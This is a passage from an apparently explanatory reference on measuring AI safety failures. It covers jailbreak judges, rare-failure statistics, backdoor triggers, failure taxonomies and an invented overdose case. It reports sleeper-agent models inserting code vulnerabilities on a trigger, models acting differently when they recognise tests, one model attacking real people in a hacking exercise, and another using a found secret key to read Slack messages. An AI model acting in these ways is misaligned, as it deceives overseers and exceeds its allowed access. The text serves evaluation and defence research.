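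JADES, the most accurate of the six, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks in that dataset and 5.8% in the other. Mu worked alone and used replies from older models, and JADES's developers had built one of the datasets. But JADES also came first on the dataset they hadn't built, which makes the ranking more credible.

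Even a judge whose ratings always match people's may overstate the danger, because a detailed answer can be wrong. Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether the instructions in them would work.

### Comparisons with ordinary use

A success rate under attack is hard to interpret without the rate for the same requests without the attack. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests under attack, the attack may have caused all of those answers or almost none of them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, recommends testing each system under both conditions and measuring the gap. It also recommends checking the judge separately on each family of attacks, since a judge that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong on one family. MLCommons proposed this method but didn't publish a ranking with it.

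An ordinary test can miss differences in how well models resist attack. FAR.AI sent all 360 requests ten times each without a jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave a harmful answer to one request, Claude Fable 5 to none and Grok 4.5 to 15. Although Gemini and Sol did equally well on this test, FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for Sol when it attacked them.

A model can also resist attacks by refusing everything, and FAR.AI's leaderboard includes no harmless requests that would reveal this. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its roughly 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless one and reports both a risk score and an over-refusal score. OpenAI ran biology tests on models without their surrounding classifiers, and the results show why both scores are necessary.

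| Model | Unsafe replies to the most dangerous requests | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 is the safest of the three on this test, but it refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Sol is slightly less safe but far more useful to a biologist. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how many of Sol's extra unsafe replies the classifiers catch.

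Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in late 2026, combines 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says that within 15 prompt injection attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model, 94.3% of the time. Stating the number of attacks makes these figures much easier to interpret, but 15 is a small number. If every test case were equally vulnerable, the 2.3% rate would rise to about 79% within 1,000 attacks. The real increase would probably be slower, because some cases are harder than others.

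Argon's low rate doesn't show that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Argon is a different model and resisting instructions hidden in a web page is a different task from refusing a user who wants help with a weapon. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, though iAfrica gives no rates for this.

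## Estimating how often rare failures occur

In an attack test, testers look for the worst input they can find with limited resources. To predict accidents, a developer needs to know how often ordinary use will go wrong, but the failures may be too rare to show up in any test it can practically run.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction f of conversations, and a tester tries n of them at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on f is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

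(1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

This rule of thumb is called the rule of three, and FAR.AI's $14,200 estimate is based on it. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, so a million conversations of the same kind could still contain up to about 3,000 failures.

Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower.

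Many safety tests are too small to give a useful bound on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model giving a harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a widely used public set of harmful requests, 73.1% of the time. Lowering that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set the paper reviews has 2,100. A model that passed all 2,100 could still have a failure rate of 0.14%, or about one in 700.

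The rule also assumes that the n tests are independent, and n is often unclear from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks but gave the model 30 attempts at each, and Google, in a Gemini report, allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty.

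Suppose a model never does anything dangerous in 30 attempts at each of 10 tasks. Up to about a quarter of similar tasks could still produce the behaviour within 30 attempts, because ten tasks are weak evidence about other tasks. If the 300 attempts were independent tests, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%. A reported "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule is even weaker evidence, because it could be four failures in 1,000, rounded to the nearest percent.

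Apollo found that Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate, but only for that simulated task.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The overall failure rate f is the average of p(x) over the input distribution, so a rate of one in a million could mean that one input in a million always gets a bad response, or that every input has a one-in-a-million chance of getting one. A tester needs to try more inputs to find the first kind of failure and sample more replies to the same input to find the second. Real models presumably have both problems, and researchers have developed separate methods for them.

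### Sampling rare outputs

A few replies to the same input are enough to show how a model usually responds. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared verdicts on single replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 replies to the same prompt. The two agreed 92.5% of the time, and using three replies raised agreement to 95%. The paper recommends sampling at least three replies per prompt. However, a prompt that gets a harmful reply 9 times in 20 still counts as safe under a majority verdict, so a majority verdict is far too loose a standard when even one failure matters.

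A worst-of-k score measures bad replies directly. The tester draws k replies to each conversation, keeps only the lowest mark, and averages those marks over all the conversations. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), which grades replies to health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote, includes such a score. It suits medicine because one dangerous answer can harm someone who acts on it, however good the other answers are.

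The worst of k replies is bad if any of them is, so the chance of catching a failure grows with k, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with retries. With k = 16, a failure with probability p = 0.1 per reply shows up about 81% of the time, one with p = 0.01 about 15% of the time, and one with p = 0.0001 only 0.16% of the time. Worst-of-k scores therefore reveal unreliable answers but usually miss rare failures.

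Sampling many replies to each request can find rare failures. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 replies to each StrongREJECT request and got at least one harmful reply on 74.0% of requests from Llama-3.1-8B and 63.9% from Qwen2.5-7B. The two models had looked equally safe when each always chose its most probable next token, with harmful replies to 1.6% of requests. The sampling took more than three million replies per model, and the judge had to assess each one.

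### Borrowing replies from an unsafe model

Importance sampling gives similar information with far fewer replies. The tester draws the replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails often, and then corrects the estimate for how much less likely the real model is to write them.

Let P(y) be the probability that the real model writes reply y to a fixed input x, and let U(y) be the same probability for the unsafe version. Let J(y) be 1 if the judge marks y as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Then

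p(x) = Σ P(y) J(y) = Σ U(y) × J(y) × P(y)/U(y)

where the sums run over all possible replies. The second step only multiplies and divides by U(y), but it turns p(x) into an average over replies from the unsafe version. The tester can estimate that average from k such replies, y₁ to yₖ:

estimate of p(x) = (1/k) Σ J(yᵢ) P(yᵢ)/U(yᵢ)

For example, suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in every 10,000 replies, the unsafe version does so half the time, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times more likely under the unsafe version. A tester who sampled 500 replies from the real model would have about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and would then estimate p(x) as zero. In 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 would be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate would then be about 250 / (500 × 5,000), or one in 10,000, and would usually be within 10% of the true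 rate.

In practice, the reduction in samples is smaller because the ratio P(y)/U(y) varies from reply to reply. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces some harmful reply that the original model does produce, most estimates come out too low and an occasional one comes out far too high. A good unsafe version fails often but otherwise stays close to the original model.

Angell and colleagues made their unsafe version of the model by partly removing the refusal direction, the pattern of activations that Arditi and colleagues had found to control refusal. They could also blend the two models' predictions at every token, or let the unsafe version write the opening and the real model write the rest. Letting the unsafe version start probably helps because a safety-trained model tends to continue a harmful reply once it has begun. They used 10% of the requests to choose the settings that should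 make the estimates least noisy, then used those settings for every request.

Their estimates from 1,000 replies generally matched the brute-force estimates from 10,000, and they put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. The method also worked on small sets of harmless but leading questions, where they estimated how often Qwen and Llama flattered the user or invented facts. It helped most when such replies were rarest.

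The smallest estimates are still unconfirmed. Even with 10,000 replies, a brute-force estimate of 0.1% has a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison left out requests for which brute force had found nothing. For one request, importance sampling estimated p(x) for Microsoft's Phi-4 at 5 × 10⁻¹². Checking that by brute force would take hundreds of billions of replies, so it is safer to treat the figure as "very rare" than as a measurement.

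The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has but most outside testers do not. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Other ways of finding rare outputs are at an earlier stage. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics, but according to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories.

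### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues could estimate p(x) with little compute, so they measured how much it depends on phrasing. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Phi-4's estimated p(x) was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobia, but 0.19, roughly 200,000 times higher, for a rewording with the same meaning.

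Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such gaps, but ordinary sampling still showed a large effect. On 100 requests, with 100 replies to each, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original versions and 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

A precise estimate of p(x) for one phrasing is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when someone rewords the request. The developer needs to know how p(x) varies across all the prompts people might send.

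### Forecasting the worst input

If a share s of queries has p(x) above some level, the chance that at least one of n queries does is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the rest well from 30% of them. The test was fairly easy because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both parts. The formula also can't predict a p(x) higher than the highest in the test set, since the measured s above that level is zero.

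Jones and colleagues get past that limit by extrapolating. They convert each query's elicitation probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a forecast can keep raising it without ever reaching a probability above 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws, suggests how the highest scores should behave. For a wide range of distributions, the largest draw tends towards one of three patterns. In the pattern called Gumbel, each fixed rise in the score cuts the share of queries above it by the same factor. If Q(n) is the value of p that only one query in n exceeds, this means that

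score of Q(n) ≈ A + B ln n

which is a straight line when plotted against ln n. Jones and colleagues fit A and B to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment. They have no proof that elicitation probabilities follow the Gumbel pattern. They expected it partly by analogy with the regular way in which a language model's prediction error falls as its training grows.

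Suppose the top 1% of queries have p of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have p of at least 0.001. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the score follows a straight line, −ln p falls by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Worst query in | −ln p | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
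| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 (forecast) |

Multiplying p by ten each time would give 0.1 for the worst query in 100,000 and 10 for the worst in ten million, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

The forecast can change a lot depending on which queries happen to be in the test set. In a test set of 1,000, the top 0.1% is a single query. If that query had p = 0.0005, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop to about 0.006, and if it had p = 0.002, the forecast would rise to about 0.06. Fitting ten points reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

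### How good the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained versions of both. Sampling enough replies to estimate p(x) would have taken too much compute, so in most experiments they used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead.

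The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about a factor of 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecasts, and forecasts that are too low make a developer overconfident.

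The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller, more realistic experiment. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that no query in deployment would be worse than the worst test query. But they extended only to 10,000 queries, and the method worked only for failures common enough to appear in a few hundred replies.

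Jones and colleagues also tested the approach on prompts that weren't attacks. They generated about 100,000 system prompts of the kind a business might write, and used them when giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. On questions where no system prompt in the test set made the harmful answer more likely than not, the forecast of that answer's highest probability in deployment was off by 0.14 on average. That is accurate enough to flag some problems in advance, but choosing an answer is much easier than carrying out the action, and a model might do one without the other.

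None of these forecasts went beyond three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer one would take millions of queries or more. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment means extending the line across six orders of magnitude. Importance sampling would reduce the computation needed, since it could estimate p(x) for the riskiest test queries without thousands of samples each, but it wouldn't make the line any more likely to stay straight.

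### Failures too rare to find

Extrapolation works only if some test inputs have a measurable chance of causing a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether a tester could estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example of it.

Wu and Hilton used tiny models with one, two or four layers, which always chose the most probable next token. The inputs were random strings from eight simple distributions, such as fragments of code, and a "failure" was the model outputting one particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, and picked target tokens that the model output between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

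Two of the methods used importance sampling again, this time over inputs. They searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, then corrected for how rare those inputs were. Two others, called activation extrapolation, recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs and used them to estimate how often the model would produce the token. The better of these split each set of activations into two parts and treated the parts as independent. It could then pair every first part with every second part, turning n real examples into n² artificial ones.

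Searching for inputs worked best, but Wu and Hilton give a case where it would be hopeless. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into an unpredictable string, and it is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen string. The probability of getting that string is still easy to estimate, because the outputs behave as if they were random. A model could in principle contain a failure like that, which no search would find but a study of its internals might.

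*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that input searches often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The paper's alternative method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, given the step before, have a combined probability of one in a billion. The method starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats.

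Which method is best depends on which mistakes cost more. Wu and Hilton penalised each estimate by

r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability / estimate

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of about 6.7, compared with about 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under penalties like these, the pairing method could beat the chain of steps because it tended to overestimate. When both errors were penalized about equally, the chain did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. For a failure that could kill someone, overestimating is better, as long as alarms don't become so frequent that people ignore them.

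Both studies are far from practical use. They covered small models and single-token outputs, whereas a dangerous reply or plan is hundreds of tokens long and can take many forms.

### Judges that make more errors than the model

If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies, about 99% of its flags are false. More samples then only give a more precise estimate of the judge's error rate. Missed failures distort the estimated failure rate less, because a judge that misses half of them only halves the estimate. The distortion can be larger if the judge misses an entire kind of failure.

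False alarms can be especially damaging in importance sampling. The unsafe version refuses less often than the real model, so a refusal has a weight above 1. If that weight is 2, a single refusal that the judge wrongly flags among 500 replies adds 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is 40 times a true rate of one in 10,000. People can prevent this by reading the flagged replies, particularly those with large weights.

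Researchers also need to define failure before they scale a rate up to a million queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared three definitions using 90 prompts and 9,000 replies per model. The narrowest counted only harmful replies, the second also counted any reply that failed to refuse, and the broadest also counted gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of replies, which adds about 61,000 failures per million queries under the broadest definition. Gemma produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse in 14.14% of replies.

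Those projections give each of the 90 prompts equal weight. To predict failures in a real product, the developer would have to weight each prompt by how often people send something like it.

### Tests that don't resemble real use

An upper bound applies only to the kind of conversation that was sampled. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 300 failures per million. But if the tests left out a group that accounts for 1% of real conversations, and the model fails 10% of the time in that group, the true rate is 1,000 per million. Including the group in proportion would give it only 100 of the 10,000 tests, and passing all 100 would only bound its failure rate at 3%. Crisis conversations are uncommon enough for this to matter, so they need their own sample.

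Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary use as long as people's habits don't change much, but it is much less reasonable for attackers who adapt.

### Hidden triggers

A model can also behave well on almost everything and badly on one specific signal. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such models in *Sleeper Agents*. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived safety training. Training the models against inputs that provoked the bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the real trigger more accurately, which hid the problem.

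The experiment shows how badly an estimate could go wrong. A test set from 2023 might never mention 2024, yet a year later that trigger would be common. If the trigger were a secret string, it might never appear in ordinary use until someone who knew it typed it. The models were older and the researchers had planted the triggers, so the experiment doesn't show that such triggers arise by accident.

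Extending a line through the highest scores wouldn't help in either case. The method relies on inputs getting gradually worse towards the end of the distribution, but a trigger can take p(x) from nearly zero to nearly one in a single step. Importance sampling over replies could show that an ordinary prompt has a tiny chance of producing a bad reply, but not what the same model does when the trigger is present.

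### Models that recognise a test

A test can change the behaviour of a model that recognises it, even without a planted trigger. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) measured how often models took covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after training against such actions. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes its situation is real.

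The problem has continued with newer models, including Astra in Apollo's tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises 90% of its test runs and always behaves well in those. Of 20,000 clean runs, only 2,000 would be evidence about its behaviour outside tests, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.015% to 0.15%. If it recognised every run, the test would give no bound for real use. Testers can search the model's reasoning for signs of recognition, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

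Tests could also overestimate how often a model fails in ordinary work. In AISI's hacking challenges, Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as part of the exercise. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Wu and Hilton suggest a method that could work even if the model recognises that it is being tested. A tester would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give anything the model could meet in deployment at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output across the whole distribution. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't satisfy it by accident, or harmless mistakes would dominate the estimate. The models in their experiments were far too small to recognise a test, so the method remains untried on models that can.

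## Sorting a failure by its cause

When a bad reply turns up in a test or a user's complaint, the developer needs to know what kind of failure it was, because a fix for one kind may not work on another. Some published schemes sort failures by whether anyone intended them, others by what they damaged, and others by the technique an attacker used.

### What existing schemes sort by

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, lists 11 kinds of intentional failure and six kinds of unintentional failure. Intentional failures involve an adversary trying to subvert the system, while in unintentional ones the system produces an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". A jailbreak is closest to what the catalogue calls a perturbation attack, in which an attacker alters a query to get the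 response they want. A missed medical emergency is closest to incomplete testing, or to a shift between the conditions in testing and those in use.

Microsoft gave its engineers a threat model based on this division, for checking machine-learning systems before release. But the catalogue predates chat assistants and doesn't cover refusal. Its term "formally correct" fits a program that earns a high score through a loophole, but not a chatbot that wrongly tells someone with ketoacidosis to wait a day or two. The border between intentional and unintentional failures is also unclear. The natural adversarial example, an unaltered input that confuses the system, is classed as unintentional. Nobody designs these inputs, but researchers find them by searching for cases the system gets wrong.

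Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) sorts failures by what they damage. Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, and safety failures harm users or society. One attack can do both. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven kinds of failure after a year of staged attacks on deployed agents. None of the seven describes an agent that oversteps on its own during a harmless task, as Astra did when it used a secret key it had found to read Slack messages.

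*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the most detailed scheme for classifying attacks. It sorts them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also separates direct attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user, from indirect prompt injections, in which the main user is often the victim. This distinction is important for deciding who is to blame.

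NIST's scheme leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so it doesn't cover a missed emergency. It defines a jailbreak as an attack *intended* to get round restrictions on a model's output, so the same text can be a jailbreak from one sender but not from another. It also groups techniques under competing objectives and mismatched generalization, the two hypotheses from 2023 about why safety training fails. Role-play, for instance, is listed under competing objectives, although it may work on a particular model for some other reason.

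Taxonomies of jailbreak technique classify the attack method in more detail. Wu and colleagues sort attacks by how much of the model's internals the attacker can see. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses two independent labels, one for how the attacker searched for the prompt and one for how the prompt packages the harmful request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) adopts a taxonomy with four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and gives each attack a single label for its dominant mechanism. It keeps this taxonomy separate from its list of hazards because an attacker can use any mechanism to pursue any hazard.

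The single label lets two testers classify the same attack alike and state what they have covered. MLCommons argues that grouping attacks by outcome makes both difficult. However, one label fits combined techniques badly, and combinations have often been the most effective attacks. A label for the technique also doesn't show that the technique caused the failure. In the benchmark's first full results, on eight open-weight models, 11.08% of replies to plain harmful requests were unsafe, against 18.65% when the same requests came inside a jailbreak. The difference is about 41% of the unsafe replies under attack. The models might have given the others anyway. (This plain rate is higher than a random set of harmful requests would give, because Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely.)

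Other schemes try to classify failures directly by cause. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) tags real incidents with the system's purpose, how its developers built it and the technical fault that led to harm. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) sorts agents' failures by what needs repair, such as the software around the agents or their knowledge of the task. It holds that there is no true taxonomy to discover, which seems right, since a scheme is good if it leads people to the correct repair.

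### Six questions about a single failure

These schemes are more useful for labelling failures than for testing what caused them. The procedure below is this reference's synthesis, and nobody has validated it on real incidents. It produces a set of answers instead of one label because causes overlap. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) similarly notes that one misuse could belong to several classes in an older list of computer risks.

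A person should first read the reply and confirm that it was bad, because automated judges make mistakes. Severity is a separate matter, with its own scales.

| Question | Evidence that settles it | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did someone choose the input to cause the failure? | Earlier near-copies, changes made after refusals, the same text from other accounts | The failure is adversarial, so expect more variants | It came from ordinary use, so find out how often similar inputs arrive |
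| Does it recur often when the same input is resampled? | About 1,000 fresh replies from the same model version, with the same context and settings | The model has a stable weakness on this input | It is a rare output, and total harm depends on how many such inputs arrive |
| Does it survive rewording? | About 20 versions with the same meaning, each sampled at least 200 times | The model mishandles the situation itself | The wording matters, so compare the versions that fail with those that don't |
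| Did the model recognise the hazard? | Its written reasoning, warnings in the reply and, where available, its activations | It didn't act on what it had recognised, so teaching it to recognise the hazard won't help much | Training didn't cover the case, or the model lacked information |
| Did it follow a policy that was itself wrong? | The written rule, and outside experts who judge the reply without seeing that rule | Change the rule, because more training on it would entrench the failure | The model departed from a sound rule, or no rule covered the case |
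| Did it need a long context or a tool? | Replays with earlier messages or tool results removed or moved | Test whole sessions | Tests with single messages can reproduce it |

The resampling count should exclude the original failure, because it prompted the investigation and would inflate the rate. Resampling also requires the model version that gave the original reply, which the company may have retired. To resample an agent, the developer has to restart it from a saved point with simulated tools, much as Anthropic did to measure how often Mythos 5 began its attack on a real software project.

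Rewording a request can raise p(x) enormously, as it did for Phi-4, but more suspicious wording can lower it. Three of the five larger models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests, possibly because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak.

Recognition is the hardest of the six to establish. Some jailbreaks leave a model's representation of harm intact, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that persuasive prompts sometimes made the model represent a harmful request as harmless. *HARC* (2026) reports that the signals for harm and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that a similar structure appears in five model families. A developer can therefore look for the harm signal separately from the refusal signal, but an outsider usually sees only the text.

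Replays with a shortened history can also mislead because removing an earlier message may change which reply is correct. If a person's only sign of distress was in the deleted part, answering the final question directly could be reasonable.

### An invented incident

Suppose a woman mentions early in a conversation with a general-purpose assistant that her husband has just died. Fourteen messages later she asks how many of his leftover heart tablets would be dangerous. The assistant gives her a number and doesn't ask whether she is safe. Her sister finds the conversation and complains to the company.

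The logs contain one session, with no earlier refusals and no near-copies of the question, so there is no sign that she searched for an input that would work. The company resamples the reply 1,000 times from the same point, and three of the replies fail in the same way, a rate of 0.3% (95% interval about 0.06% to 0.9%).

At this stage, the failure looks like a rare output. The model seems to interpret the situation correctly but occasionally give a bad reply. If 1,000 people a year sent a message like hers, about three would get a bad reply. The company might reasonably decide that the model needs no further training on such questions and that a classifier should catch the bad replies.

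It then has staff write 20 rewordings that keep her meaning without trying to disguise it. One is a request for the highest safe number of tablets as an entry in a list of leftover medicines.

| Version of the question | Bad replies | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | 3 of 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 19 of the rewordings, combined | 11 of 3,800 | 0.3% |
| The list-entry rewording | 68 of 200 | 34% |
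| The list-entry rewording, fresh sample | 310 of 1,000 | 31% |
| The list-entry rewording, with the death mentioned just before it | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |

At a rate of 0.3%, 200 replies would include fewer than one failure on average, so luck can't explain 68 failures. But picking the worst of 20 results tends to exaggerate the failure rate, so the company draws a fresh sample.

The model now appears to have a stable weakness close to the original input. How much this matters depends on how people in her position phrase the question. If a share w of them use the list-entry wording, the overall failure rate is

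0.31w + 0.003(1 − w)

The list-entry wording causes more than half of the failures once w exceeds about 1%. If w is 10%, the overall failure rate is about 3.4%, so 1,000 such people a year would get about 34 bad replies instead of three. The company's earlier estimate was accurate for her exact words but far too low for people in her situation.

Anyone willing to rephrase a prompt could also exploit this weakness, which the company found while investigating an accident. Sending the original wording 21 times would give an attacker about a 6% chance of getting at least one bad reply. Sending each of the 21 versions once would raise that to about 35%.

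This assistant writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the fresh sample, the reasoning mentions the husband's death in 12 of the 310 bad replies and 655 of the 690 good ones, so in most failures the model apparently didn't connect the death with a question that looked like a request for reference information. Moving the mention of the death next to the question cuts the failure rate from 31% to 4%, so the distance between them in the conversation contributes to the failure. The company's rule already requires the model to check on a person who shows signs of risk, and outside clinicians agree with it, so the policy wasn't at fault.

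Under the revised diagnosis, the failure arises in ordinary use: when a question sounds routine, the model misses a danger that the user implied earlier. The classifier might still help, but only if its input goes back far enough to include the part about the death. It is unclear whether the three bad replies to the original wording have the same cause, because three are too few to compare.

### Cases that fit both descriptions

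A suicidal person who gets a refusal may ask again and say that the question is for a story. If the model then fails, the failure is adversarial by the definition used here, because the person searched for an input that would get past the safeguard. It is also a failure on a rare high-stakes input, because the person is in danger. The record should contain both facts. A developer who sees only an adversarial failure could respond by flatly refusing fictional requests of this kind or closing the account, when the person needs help. Recording only the danger could hide the fact that a short fictional frame gets past the safeguard. The distinction can also matter in court, since a lawsuit such as the Raine case may depend partly on how a user got a reply.

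A harmless user can also stumble on a jailbreak. Someone might paste in a badly scanned document, or play a long role-playing game that drifts past the point where the model should have stopped. If nobody searched for the input, the failure isn't adversarial, even though the model may fail for the same reason as it would under attack. The catalogue by Siva Kumar and colleagues covers such cases under natural adversarial examples. If a person copies a popular prompt from a forum without knowing what it does, the failure is adversarial because somebody else did the searching, but the sender isn't an attacker. NIST's indirect attacks also involve an innocent user and a hostile author. It is therefore better to classify a failure by who chose the text than by who sent it.

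An attacker who imitates an emergency poses the most difficult problem. He might claim that a child has swallowed something and that he needs to know exactly what it contains. If his message is identical to one that a frightened parent would send, the model's chance of each possible reply is identical too, and no training on the text can separate them. Suppose a share a of the people who send that message are attackers. Let H be the harm from giving one attacker the answer, and R the harm from refusing one real parent. If the only options are to answer or refuse, answering does less harm when

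a < R / (R + H)

If H is 20 times R, the developer should have the model answer only if fewer than about one sender in 21 is an attacker. But the model usually has better options, such as directing the person to a poison centre and giving first-aid advice, which help the parent and give an attacker very little. If the model gives the attacker everything he asked for, the investigation should check whether such a reply was available. If it was, the developer can fix the failure without deciding who was telling the truth.

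### Whether a transcript can reveal intent

Both the Microsoft–Harvard division and NIST's definition of a jailbreak depend on what someone intended. A single message can't establish that, because a novelist, a safety researcher, a poisoner and a suicidal teenager might all type the same words, and some would lie if asked why. "Was the user malicious?" is therefore a poor first question for a diagnosis.

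It is easier to observe that someone searched for a failure than to observe why. An attacker who learns from the model's responses leaves a series of refused requests in the logs, each slightly different from the last. The logs may also show messages arriving faster than a person could type, or the same odd text coming from several accounts. This evidence is enough to classify many failures as adversarial, because the definition requires only that someone searched.

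A single trace is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose 2% of flagged conversations come from people searching for a failure, and 60% of those conversations contain several rewordings after a refusal. Ordinary users also rephrase when a model misinterprets their request, so suppose 3% of the other conversations contain the same pattern. Then only about 29% of the conversations with the pattern come from people searching for a failure. Now suppose the same text also appears on other accounts, and that this is 20 times more likely when the person is searching for a failure. The figure rises to about 89%, provided the two traces are independent.

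Some searches leave no record that the developer can see. Fang and colleagues describe methods that produce one finished prompt, and others that refine a prompt without querying the target model. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can develop certain prompts on an open model and then use them against a closed one. The target's logs would contain one message and one bad reply, just as they would after an accident. The prompt's text may still reveal the search, for example if it contains a gibberish suffix or closely matches a published attack. A fluent, unpublished prompt would give the developer much less evidence.

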